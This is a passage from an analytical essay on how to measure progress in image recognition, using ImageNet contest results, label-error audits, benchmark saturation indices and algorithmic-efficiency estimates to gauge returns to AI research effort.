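Most of the slowdown was in 2016. The winners gained at a rate of 0.23 a year between the 2015 and 2016 results and 0.36 a year between the last two, so progress had partly recovered by the time the contest closed. Two short intervals are weak evidence for a trend, especially as Erdil and Sevilla found that the size of individual records varies enormously. Still, the best estimate from this record is that returns declined at the beginning of 2016, a little over three years after AlexNet.

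### Gains per entry, and the harder tasks

Dividing each year's gain by the number of entries gives a crude measure of research productivity. In 2012 it was 1.97 units of log odds per 100 entries, because of AlexNet. It fell to 0.48 in 2013 and stayed close to that level in 2014 (0.51) and 2015 (0.42), even though the number of entries nearly doubled. It was lower in 2016 (0.11) and 2017 (0.25).

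Pooling the years makes the comparison less sensitive to any single contest. The winners gained 0.46 per 100 entries from 2013 to 2015 and 0.17 in the last two contests. The midpoints of the two periods are 2.4 years apart, so research productivity fell by about 35% a year, a half-life of 1.6 years. This decline is faster than the top of the range in Besiroglu's dissertation but slower than the 47% a year implied by Erdil and colleagues' count of computer vision authors.

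The number of entries is a poor measure of research effort. The count includes object detection from 2013 onward and detection in video from 2015 onward, so it increasingly overstates the work on classification. It also leaves out everyone who used ImageNet without entering the contest, a group that must have grown quickly. In 2015 the organisers stopped running classification as a separate task and required teams to submit a box around each object along with its label. Teams that cared only about labels could still enter by drawing the box around the whole picture.

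The other tasks help show whether researchers ran out of ideas or the test ran out of room to measure improvement, because scores on them were much further from perfect. The object detection task covered 200 categories, and the organisers scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. The best score rose from 0.23 in 2013 to 0.44 in 2014, 0.62 in 2015, 0.66 in 2016 and 0.73 in 2017.

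In log odds, the detection gains were 0.99, 0.74, 0.18 and 0.33. The gains for the last two years are almost the same as those in classification, which were 0.18 and 0.29. Gains in localization, in which a program labels one object and draws a box around it, also fell, from 1.23 in 2015 to 0.17 and 0.23 in the next two years. A detection score of 0.66 leaves plenty of room for improvement, so a ceiling can't explain why progress in detection slowed when it did.

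The detection series has its own flaws. Average precision is not a share of correct answers, so log odds suit it less well, and the 2014 winner trained on outside data. The organisers also replaced part of the test set between contests. That last flaw helps the comparison in one respect, because teams could not have tuned their systems to exactly the same images every year.

The three tasks shared a set of methods. Microsoft's 2015 team won all three with residual networks, or ResNets, in which shortcuts between layers make it practical to train networks of more than 100 layers. This one idea made 2015 an exceptional year for all three tasks, so 2016 was bound to look weak by comparison. This supports the view that returns depend on a few large ideas arriving at irregular times, but it is less clear that such ideas were becoming rarer.

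### The human benchmark

Popular accounts often give 2015 as the year computers overtook people at recognising images. The comparison uses a human error rate of 5.1%, which Russakovsky and colleagues measured in one person.

Annotators in the study used a web page that showed a test photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and chose five categories per photograph. Untrained people did badly, mostly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the study relied on two people who had practised. The first trained on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, with an error of 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The second trained on only 100 images, labelled 258, and had an error of 12.0%.

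Five months later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94% on the full test set, the first published result below the human figure of 5.1%. The human figure is based on a sample of 1,500 images, so its 95% margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points either way, and the difference of 0.16 points is well within that margin. The paper warns that its result doesn't show that machine vision is better than human vision in general.

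The 5.1% error rate also understates human ability. AI Impacts points out that few people label ImageNet, so nobody knows how well talented people could do with long training. The first annotator made about 76 mistakes. Of these, 28 involved fine distinctions, such as those between the more than 120 kinds of dog, and 18 occurred because the annotator overlooked the right category. Without these mistakes, the error rate would have been 2.0%. Both annotators labelled 204 of the images, and they were both wrong on only 2.4% of them.

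The 5.1% mark therefore reflects familiarity with ImageNet's list of categories more than eyesight. It also did not hold back progress, since the largest gain of the deep learning years, 0.66 in 2015, took the winning error below it.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) found that models caught up with people much later than earlier comparisons had suggested. They spent a year working with five trained labellers, who first recorded every category that correctly described each of 40,000 images, so that neither people nor models would lose points for naming a second object. The labellers then took the test themselves. Only the newest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, people were still about four percentage points ahead of the best model.

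### Top-1 accuracy after 2012

After the contest ended, researchers mostly reported top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public. Top-1 accuracy is stricter because a program gets only one guess per image. Scores on these images are also easier to inflate, even unintentionally, because anyone can check a design against the labels as often as they like.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton) reported a top-1 error of 37.5%, or 62.5% accuracy, for AlexNet on the 2010 test images. On the 2012 validation images, the paper's best combination of networks trained without extra data reached 61.9% accuracy. By the end of 2015, a single ResNet reached 80.6% with the same training images and about the same number of parameters (the numbers a network learns).

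Extra data became decisive in 2018. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan and colleagues trained a very large network to predict the hashtags on 940 million Instagram photographs, then adapted it to ImageNet. In *Self-training with Noisy Student Improves ImageNet Classification* (2019), Xie and colleagues used one network to label 300 million images and trained a larger one on the results. Yu and colleagues' *CoCa* (2022) had 2.1 billion parameters and learned from billions of images with labels or captions. The best result without outside images at about that time came from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), in which He and colleagues hid most of each picture and trained a network to reconstruct the hidden parts.

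| Year | Model | Top-1 accuracy | Extra images | Parameters | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, five networks combined | 61.9% | none | 60 million each | 0.49 |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 80.6% | none | 60 million | 1.43 |
| 2018 | Instagram-trained ResNeXt | 85.4% | 940 million | 829 million | 1.77 |
| 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | 300 million | 480 million | 2.03 |
| 2021 | Masked autoencoder | 87.8% | none | 632 million | 1.97 |
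| 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | billions | 2.1 billion | 2.31 |

The log odds of top-1 accuracy rose by 0.31 a year from 2012 to 2015 and by 0.13 a year from 2015 to 2022, even with outside data and a 35-fold increase in model size. Without outside data, the later rate was 0.09. The slow rise continued in 2023 with the OmniVec model, whose 92.4% was the highest accuracy that Papers With Code listed.

So the slowdown after 2015 extended beyond the last two contests. Later gains also came from both new ideas and larger purchases of data and hardware. A network ten times the size might gain two percentage points with several clever inventions or almost none, and its accuracy would be the same either way.

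Outside data made little difference in the last ImageNet contest, in 2017. One team entered both divisions, with an error of 2.74% using only the supplied images and 2.71% after adding about 33,000 pictures of its own and a larger selection from ImageNet. The gains from 2018 onwards required thousands of times more images.

### New photographs and new labels

A test can become a less reliable measure of progress as researchers adapt to its particular images. Each team keeps and publishes the designs that happen to score well, and the next team builds on them. After some years, the field's models could be better at classifying those 50,000 images without being better at anything else.

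For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, which had supplied many of the originals, and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Crowd workers marked which candidate pictures belonged to each category. The researchers then ran more than 60 existing models on the new set, and accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points for most of them.

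The order of the models barely changed on the new test. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the old ones, and each point gained on the original test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. If the field had been adapting to the original test images, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from.

Their scores can also show whether the slowdown appears on pictures that nobody had tuned a model for. On the old images, the tested versions of AlexNet, ResNet-152 and PNASNet (a late 2017 model whose structure a search program chose) scored 56.5%, 78.3% and 82.9%. The first two scores are lower than in the table above because all three are for single networks with simple scoring. On the new images, the three models scored 44.0%, 67.0% and 72.2%.

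Measured in log odds, accuracy rose by 1.02 on the old images and 0.95 on the new ones from AlexNet to ResNet-152, then by 0.30 and 0.25 from ResNet-152 to PNASNet. The first two models are about three years apart and the last two about two, so the yearly rate of improvement fell by 57% on the old test and 61% on the new one. Overuse of the old test images therefore did not cause the slowdown.

At least part of the general drop in accuracy came from how the new pictures were chosen. Recht and colleagues used crowd workers' votes to match the difficulty of the old set, but the votes were a noisy measure of how clear each picture was. When they kept only the pictures that workers agreed on most, average accuracy was about two points higher than on the original test. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) corrected for the noise and accounted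 for roughly two thirds of the drop. Yet Shankar's five labellers did equally well on both sets while every model did worse on the new one, which suggests that some of the drop is due to a weakness in the models.

A test can also stop being a useful measure of progress because its labels are wrong. When Russakovsky and colleagues inspected the human and computer mistakes, they found only about five incorrect labels in 1,500 images, or 0.3%. Researchers who later audited the labels specifically to find errors found far more.

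*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets. Software flagged images whose official label differed from a trained model's confident prediction, and five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged image without being told which label was the official one. In ImageNet's validation set, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the images. This is a minimum, since the method can miss an error when the model's prediction matches the wrong label.

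Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of models largely intact. But on the mislabelled images, small models tended to give the right answer more often than large ones. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that a ResNet with 18 layers would beat one with 50 if the share of such images in the test were six percentage points higher. Large models are apparently better at learning the patterns in the labelling errors, which raises their scores on the original labels.

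In *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the same validation images. They gathered candidate labels from a range of trained models and asked human raters which ones fitted. The raters accepted 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and none for the remaining 3,163. A model's prediction now counted as correct if it matched any accepted label.

Older models that improved on the original labels improved almost as much on the new ones. Among the most recent models the link was weaker, and part of each reported gain disappeared under the new labels. The original labels scored only about 90% against the new ones, and the best models of 2020 had just passed that score. Beyer and colleagues concluded that the original labels were no longer a good guide to which of two leading models was better.

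For *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed by hand every mistake that a few of the best models made on the images with multiple labels, where such models already scored above 97%. Nearly half of these "mistakes" were acceptable answers, but about 40% were plainly wrong to a human reviewer. The researchers collected 68 of the worst into a test. A good classifier should get almost all of them right, but the models of the time fell far short of that.

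### How high a score is attainable

The audits give different maximums for accuracy depending on how one scores the answers. If at least 5.8% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that always names the right object can reach at most 94.2% top-1 accuracy. Pictures with several objects lower this maximum further, because the classifier has to guess which object the labeller chose. On Beyer's figures, such a classifier would agree with the official label about 90% of the time.

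CoCa and OmniVec have nevertheless scored 91.0% and 92.4%, which is possible because many labelling quirks are predictable. For instance, ImageNet has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and a model may learn which kind of photograph tends to carry which label. Gains in this range therefore come partly from imitating ImageNet's labellers more closely.

If the highest achievable accuracy is below 100%, the later improvements are larger than ordinary log odds suggest. With a maximum of 94.2%, the adjusted log odds of top-1 accuracy rose by 0.38 a year from 2012 to 2015 and by 0.22 a year from 2015 to 2022. The rate fell by 41%, compared with 59% when the assumed maximum is 100%. Label errors could therefore explain a fair part of the long slowdown, but not most of it.

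One can put a limit on the effect for the contest years. Many bad labels don't matter under top-5 scoring, because the official label only has to be one of five guesses. The winners progressed as fast after December 2015 as before it only if the highest attainable top-5 accuracy was about 98.4%. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham et al., 2021) later reported 98.8% on the validation images, which the organisers drew from the same collection as the test images. The highest attainable accuracy on the test images must have been at least 98.8% too, unless the two sets differ more than anyone has noticed.

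If the highest possible accuracy is 98.8%, the winners gained 0.63 a year before December 2015 and 0.52 a year after it, which reduces the slowdown from 44% to 19%. If it is 99.7%, the maximum implied by Russakovsky's count of bad labels, the rates are 0.55 and 0.33, and the slowdown is still 40%. The same corrections apply to gains per entry. By that measure, research productivity would fall by 24% a year with the lower maximum and 35% a year with no correction, so its half-life would be between 1.6 and 2.5 years.

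Since these calculations are sensitive to a few images in every thousand, the contest results alone can't establish how much of the slowdown was due to scarcer ideas. The detection results and the new photographs are better evidence that scarcer ideas caused some of it. By 2020 the leading models had reached the accuracy range in which the labels were doubtful, so top-1 gains after that date are poor evidence of either a rise or a fall in research productivity.

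### Saturation on ImageNet and other benchmarks

Saturation, in which scores have reached a test's inherent ceiling, is easy to confuse with a pause in progress. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from two other reasons why a record might stop improving: the technology may be stuck, or researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark.

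One study sorted the record results over time on 654 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing by the shape of their curves. Each benchmark had at least five results spread over a year or more, and some had more than one measure of performance, giving 1,079 curves. Of these, 460 grew steadily, 378 came close to their final level early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a time before a sudden rise. The study uses ImageNet as its example of steady growth.

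The benchmark received that label even though progress on it had slowed by more than half, because Ott and colleagues used raw scores, scaled from the first result to the latest. On that scale, a curve that keeps rising looks like continued progress. They also had no independent estimate of the ceiling for most benchmarks, because finding the true limits of thousands of them would have been impractical.

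Their data do show how much of the field stayed with image classification. Intensive work on it began in 2013, earlier than on most tasks, and researchers were still setting records well into 2021. The most popular 5% of computer vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95% combined, so researchers may plausibly have crowded onto a few benchmarks. For many other benchmarks, nobody reported a new record from 2019 onwards.

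Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, avoid the need for a known ceiling by asking whether a benchmark still separates the leading models. They take the scores of the top five, s₁ to s₅, and compare the gap between first and fifth with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α]

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of test items. The index is close to 1 when the top five scores differ by no more than noise and close to 0 when they are far apart. In ordinary statistics α would be 1. Akhtar and colleagues set it to 0.5, so that a test with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. They did this to keep a few huge benchmarks from looking unsaturated merely because of their size.

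The index was at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation, for 29 of 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. It was at least 0.9 for 14. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is in the expected direction but not statistically significant. Age and test set size were still the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included all the benchmarks' properties.

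Keeping the test items secret did not seem to delay saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret items. Benchmarks written by experts took longer to saturate than others of similar age. Selection may also partly explain the weak effect of age. Most of the benchmarks were included because developers had used them in at least five reports since 2022. Developers have little reason to keep reporting a test on which every model gets the same score, so old benchmarks that saturated quickly would be missing from the sample.

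Changing α from 0.5 to 1 roughly preserved the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation classes. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so it would be close to 1 if the five best models all scored about 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation instead of saturation because a new kind of model might spread the scores out again.

In ImageNet's contest, for example, the index calculated from the top five teams' best entries was 0.18 in 2014, 0.44 in 2015, 0.96 in 2016 and 0.58 in 2017. With α at 1, it is practically zero in every year, since 100,000 images are enough to detect very small differences. The winner's lead over the runner-up followed a similar pattern, falling from 9,750 images in 2012 to 660 in 2014 and 14 in 2015. In 2016, according to ImageNet's results, it was 40.

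By the index, ImageNet was very highly saturated in 2016. Retiring it on those grounds would have been a year too early, because the 2017 winner beat the runner-up by 230 images and cut the previous year's error by a quarter. The top teams of 2016 had similar scores below the ceiling, probably because they were all refining the same residual networks.

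## Training compute needed for a fixed accuracy

When ImageNet accuracy is close to its maximum, a few wrong labels can hide a year of progress. One way to avoid this is to pick an accuracy that researchers reached long ago and measure how much computation newer methods need to reach it. That amount can keep halving long after accuracy scores can no longer rise. Wrong labels also matter much less, because the target is far below the accuracy at which they limit a classifier.

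Computer scientists judge sorting programs by the number of steps they need to put a list in perfect order. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applies the same idea to image recognition. Hernandez and Brown object to accuracy records partly because most papers don't separate the gains due to better methods from those due to larger computers. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed for a fixed result, separates the two. It can serve as A in the law of motion, with a growth rate of 0.693 divided by the doubling time in years.

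### Matching AlexNet with less computation

Hernandez and Brown retrained about 15 well-known image classifiers, mostly from open-source code, and recorded when each one first matched AlexNet. Their own copy of AlexNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, a few points below the published version, and this became the target. They then compared the models by

training compute = operations per image × images per epoch × epochs

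An epoch is one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The table lists AlexNet and each model that set a new efficiency record. The last column assumes that AlexNet's training stopped after 62 epochs, a correction discussed below.

| Model | Date | Epochs | Operations per image (billions) | Efficiency gain over AlexNet | Gain if AlexNet stops at 62 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
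| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 | 7.6 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 | 14 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 | 17 |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 | 30 |

By 2019, training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown report that training efficiency doubled every 16 months, a continuous growth rate of 0.52 a year. Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer hardware, would have cut the cost of training by a factor of 11 over the same period.

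Models reduced training compute in different ways. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but needed 8 epochs instead of 90. ShuffleNet needed more epochs than GoogLeNet but far fewer operations per image.

ResNet is missing from the list, although it brought the largest gain of the contest's deep learning years. ResNet-50, a version with 50 layers, needed almost twice as much computation as GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and VGG-11 needed 38% more than AlexNet itself. Their designers wanted high final accuracy, which an easy target doesn't measure. Using a fixed target therefore avoids the problem of a ceiling on accuracy, but it misses much of the work at the frontier.

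The series also leaves out the efficiency gain from AlexNet itself. Nobody measured how much computation the older methods would have needed to match AlexNet, and Hernandez and Brown argue that such first achievements might involve unmeasured efficiency gains of 100-fold or more. Because the series starts at AlexNet, it has no earlier rate for comparison and can't test the 2012 reset directly. It can only show whether efficiency grew unusually fast in the first years afterwards.

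Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain mainly to sparser connections between the parts of a network, batch normalization (which rescales the signals inside a network so it learns faster), residual connections, automated searches for good designs, and networks better sized for the task. They measured few of these separately. In one test, shrinking a ResNet-50 to suit the easy accuracy target made it 2.1 times as efficient.

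Part of the efficiency gain recorded in 2017 and 2018 came from ideas that were already two or three years old. In 2017, ShuffleNet combined sparsity, which had inspired GoogLeNet in 2014, with batch normalization and residual connections, which both appeared in 2015. EfficientNet's designers relied on an automated search, but the figures for its 1.8-fold gain over ShuffleNet v2 include only the final training run, not the computation spent on searching.

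### The apparent burst before GoogLeNet

If easy ideas were plentiful just after 2012, efficiency should have grown fastest then, and at first sight it did. *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of records kept by OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, dates AlexNet to 1 June 2012 and GoogLeNet to 17 September 2014. Efficiency rose 4.3-fold between the two, which is 2.1 doublings in 27.5 months, or one every 13 months. From GoogLeNet to EfficientNet, it doubled 3.4 times in 56 months, or once every 17 months.

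Most of this difference comes from how long Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet. They ran it for 90 epochs, but after 62 it had already reached 78.8%, 0.3 points below its final accuracy. As they acknowledge, stopping there would have reduced the total gain from 44 to 30. All of the reduction falls on the period before GoogLeNet, because the comparison between GoogLeNet and EfficientNet doesn't involve AlexNet. The doubling time for that early period rises to 17.6 months, compared with 16.8 months afterwards, so early progress no longer looks faster.

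The learning rate schedule affects the early period just as much. The learning rate sets how much a network changes after each batch of images. Hernandez and Brown smoothed its schedule for every model except AlexNet, which often made the models look two to four times as efficient. Any such benefit shows up as progress between 2012 and 2014, even though the original GoogLeNet did not use the smoother schedule. If the smoother schedule doubled GoogLeNet's measured efficiency, the corrected gain of 3.0 would shrink to 1.5, and the early doubling time would be four years.

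Early progress may also have been faster than the corrected figure implies. The copy of AlexNet started training from better initial settings than the original, which made the old model look more efficient than it was. And if progress is measured from October 2012, when ImageNet released the contest results, the early doubling time is 11 months, or 15 months after the 62-epoch correction. Estimates of the early doubling time therefore range from 11 months to four years, so the series can't show whether progress was faster before GoogLeNet.

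Efficiency also improved unevenly in the later years, doubling every 23 months between GoogLeNet and MobileNet but every 13 months between MobileNet and EfficientNet. Accuracy records on ImageNet had slowed by then. Efficiency may have sped up anyway because researchers' goals changed. They designed MobileNet and ShuffleNet for phones and wanted to minimise computation. This series doesn't show whether the faster pace lasted, since OpenAI last changed its list on 1 June 2020.

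As a check, Hernandez and Brown tried a harder target, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. They found a tenfold gain by 2019 and a doubling time of 17 months, close to their main result. But that doubling time looks too long. ResNet's contest results came out in December 2015 and EfficientNet appeared in May 2019, so a tenfold gain means a doubling every 12.5 months. OpenAI's list dates ResNet-50 to January 2015, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The list's compute figures for the two models differ by a factor of 23 instead of ten, which would shorten the doubling time to nine months. Both the 12.5-month and nine-month estimates imply faster progress at the harder target than in the main result.

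### The nine-month estimate

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, reached a faster rate without retraining anything. They started from a collection of 124 computer vision models and fitted one equation to the published accuracy, compute, training data and year of each model. They left out reimplementations, and also models designed by automated search. Apart from random noise, the fitted equation is

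top-1 accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 · (year − 2012) + 0.154 · ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 · (year − 2012) + 0.063 · ln(data)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Because the two shares multiply, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. The equation measures compute and data as multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. It then predicts an accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, which is about what AlexNet scored.

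One year of progress in algorithms adds 0.159 to C. Achieving the same gain with compute alone would require raising ln(compute) by 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, which means using 2.8 times the compute. Efficiency therefore doubles every 0.693 × 0.154/0.159 = 0.67 years, or eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on many random resamples of the data, the average doubling time was nine months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months.

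The yearly improvement in D was too small to distinguish from zero. New algorithms mostly helped researchers use less computation, and there is little sign that they reduced the number of images needed.

Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for the gap between their nine months and the earlier 16. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target and easy targets understate progress. Their own calculations for different targets don't support this:

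| Target top-1 accuracy | Time for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

At 60% accuracy, close to AlexNet's level, the equation still implies a halving time less than half the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found. The other explanation is that retrained copies of old models benefit from modern software libraries, which hides some progress. But a faster library speeds up a computer's operations and usually doesn't change their number, so it could affect only the models whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from training time. A simpler explanation is the wide margin of error in Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, since 16 months is well within their interval.

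The choice of target does matter near the frontier. For a 2012 method limited to ImageNet's own images, σ(D) is 0.86, so the equation limits its accuracy to 86% however much compute it uses. As the target approaches that limit, the compute an old method would need grows without bound, and a slightly newer method appears enormously more efficient. Fixing the accuracy therefore solves the ceiling problem only when the target is modest.

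No single number can describe efficiency at every scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 handwriting network with modern techniques. Several helped, and the error rate fell by more than half with no extra data or compute. A miniature vision transformer performed poorly at that scale, though larger versions do very well on images. An innovation like this may look useless at AlexNet's scale but be essential for a far larger network.

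### How much of the progress came from algorithms

The same equation can divide the improvement between two models into the parts due to algorithms, compute and data. Because the three interact, the size of each part depends on the order in which they change. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the effect of each in every possible order and took the average, which is called its Shapley value.

| Older model | Newer model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
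|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

ResNeXt-101 is a refinement of ResNet, while BiT-L and ViT-e are much larger models that were also trained on outside images. Algorithms account for about two thirds of the early progress and a quarter to a third of the later progress.

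The share fell because researchers increased compute and data so much. The fall is not evidence that good ideas were running out, because the equation assumes that algorithms improve efficiency at the same rate every year and so could not have shown a slowdown. Erdil and Besiroglu say they would have preferred to estimate a separate efficiency level for each year, but they had too few models, and most of those were from the later years. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace was really constant.

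Algorithms' contribution to accuracy can still fall steeply while efficiency grows steadily. The log odds of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.31 a year from 2012 to 2015 and by 0.13 a year from 2015 to 2022. If algorithms caused 65% of the early rise and 33% of the later one (Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates in log odds), they contributed about 0.20 a year at first and 0.04 a year afterwards. In the equation, this happens because the data term becomes the main limit, so saving compute no longer helps much.

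The decline in research productivity therefore depends on whether A measures reductions in training compute or gains in accuracy. Measured by efficiency at a modest accuracy target, progress was roughly steady, and productivity fell only because more people were working on it. But progress slowed by nearly 80% between the two periods when measured by what algorithms added to the log odds of the best scores. The periods' midpoints are about five years apart, so this would add roughly 0.3 a year to the decline caused by growing research input, though that estimate depends heavily on the fitted shares.

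### Returns to research effort in computer vision

Erdil and colleagues based their estimate of r for computer vision (1.44, with a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42) on this nine-month doubling time alone. They used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. They gave both β and λ a starting median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.08 to 12.7, which implies a starting range from 0.027 to 37.5 for the ratio r.

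One observation can narrow a range that wide to a factor of three partly because of another starting assumption. Erdil and colleagues set the time scale so that efficiency and research input would typically both grow exponentially, in which case r equals the ratio of their growth rates, 1.45. The result is in effect this ratio with a margin of error. The researchers caution that their choice of time scale has a large influence, because slower progress tends to count as evidence of diminishing returns in the calculation.

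The separate exponents are less believable than their ratio. The median for λ is 1.41, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.7. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call such exponents unrealistic but hope that the ratio is still reasonably accurate. They repeated the estimate counting papers instead of authors and again got a central value above 1 for computer vision, with wide uncertainty.

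Even the interval for r is too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the nine-month doubling time. Erdil and Besiroglu's interval for the doubling time runs from 3.6 to 25 months. If research input grew at 0.64 a year, r would be 3.7 at the lower limit and 0.5 at the upper. Hernandez and Brown's doubling time of 16 months gives 0.8. The evidence from vision therefore doesn't establish that r was above 1.

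The value of 1 would not be an exact threshold here in any case. Epoch AI points out that the vision data measure the compute needed to train a model, while the argument about self-accelerating progress concerns the compute needed to run one. The two may have fallen at similar rates, though. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to run a classifier at AlexNet's level fell 18-fold in five years, halving about every 15 months.

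The half-life of research productivity is less sensitive to the doubling time of efficiency, because in steady growth it depends only on how fast research input grows. The count of authors implies that input grew at a rate of 0.64 a year, which gives a half-life of 13 months whether efficiency doubled every nine months or every 16.

Even if efficiency really did grow faster before GoogLeNet, the answer would not change much. If the doubling time lengthened from 13 to 17 months, the growth rate of efficiency fell by 22% between the midpoints of the two periods, which are 3.5 years apart. This adds 0.07 a year to the decline in research productivity. Input growth adds 0.64 a year, nine times as much, so the count of researchers needs closer examination than the count of operations.

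### Narrow and broad counts of research input

Growth of 0.64 a year for ten years is about a 580-fold increase. Taken literally, this means a researcher in 2022 was about 580 times less productive than one in 2012. Some of the decline may be real, but much of this figure comes from which researchers were counted at the start.

The count by Erdil and colleagues includes only researchers who published on deep learning for vision. It must have started very low, because most people in the field still used hand-designed features in 2012. As those people switched to neural networks, they entered the count as if they were new researchers. Suppose that a field starts with 1,000 researchers, 20 of whom use deep learning, and ten years later has 5,000, of whom 4,500 do. The number of deep learning researchers has grown 225-fold, an exponential rate of 0.54 a year, while the total number of researchers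 has grown fivefold, a rate of 0.16 a year. If progress was steady, the half-life of research productivity would be 15 months by the first count and 4.3 years by the second.

There is a case for the narrow count, because someone who spent 2013 refining hand-designed features did little to make deep networks more efficient. But the count also omits people who did contribute. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which helped language models but were inspired mainly by work in computer vision. Vision transformers, in turn, adapted a design from language processing.

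The narrow count also includes irrelevant work, since many authors with both tags were applying existing networks to new kinds of images and weren't trying to reduce the compute needed for training. Forethought guesses that hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do research on AI software and that the vast majority are not trying to advance the state of the art. If applied work grew faster than work on better methods, even a perfect count of deep learning authors would overstate the growth of the relevant input.

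A direct count of people working on image recognition would be the natural replacement, but it would still miss contributions from neighbouring fields. Three other series show roughly how much the answer could change.

Erdil and colleagues' count for reinforcement learning did not require a deep learning tag. Dividing their efficiency growth rate by their simple estimate of r implies that this count grew at about 0.46 a year between 2015 and 2019. The count covers a different field, which was also booming, but it isn't affected by researchers changing labels.

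Money is a broader measure. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, while investment through public offerings, mergers and acquisitions rose from $5 billion to $23 billion. The total grew about fivefold, or 0.27 a year. Much of this money paid for things other than research, and if salaries rose, the number of researchers it could pay for grew more slowly than the total.

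Forethought uses a much broader measure for algorithms in general, based on the number of American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Both grew by around 7% a year from 1970 to 2014. Most of that period came before deep learning, so this figure is best seen as an extreme case.

| Measure of research input | Growth per year | Yearly fall in research productivity | Half-life | r with a 9-month doubling | r with a 16-month doubling |
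|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors on deep learning for vision | 0.64 | 47% | 13 months | 1.45 | 0.8 |
| Authors on reinforcement learning | 0.46 | 37% | 18 months | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Investment in AI companies | 0.27 | 24% | 2.6 years | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Programming jobs and degrees | 0.07 | 7% | 10 years | 13 | 7 |

Each row assumes the same steady progress in efficiency. The last row is too broad to be a credible measure of work on image recognition, since it would imply that efficiency doubled 13 times for each doubling of effort.

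All four measures leave out the computing power that researchers used for experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an estimate that differences in compute explain 71% of the variation in performance among ImageNet models. Their own elasticities for image classification, 0.35 for team quality and 0.14 for compute, suggest a rough way to combine people and machines:

growth of combined input = (0.35 × growth of people + 0.14 × growth of compute) / 0.49

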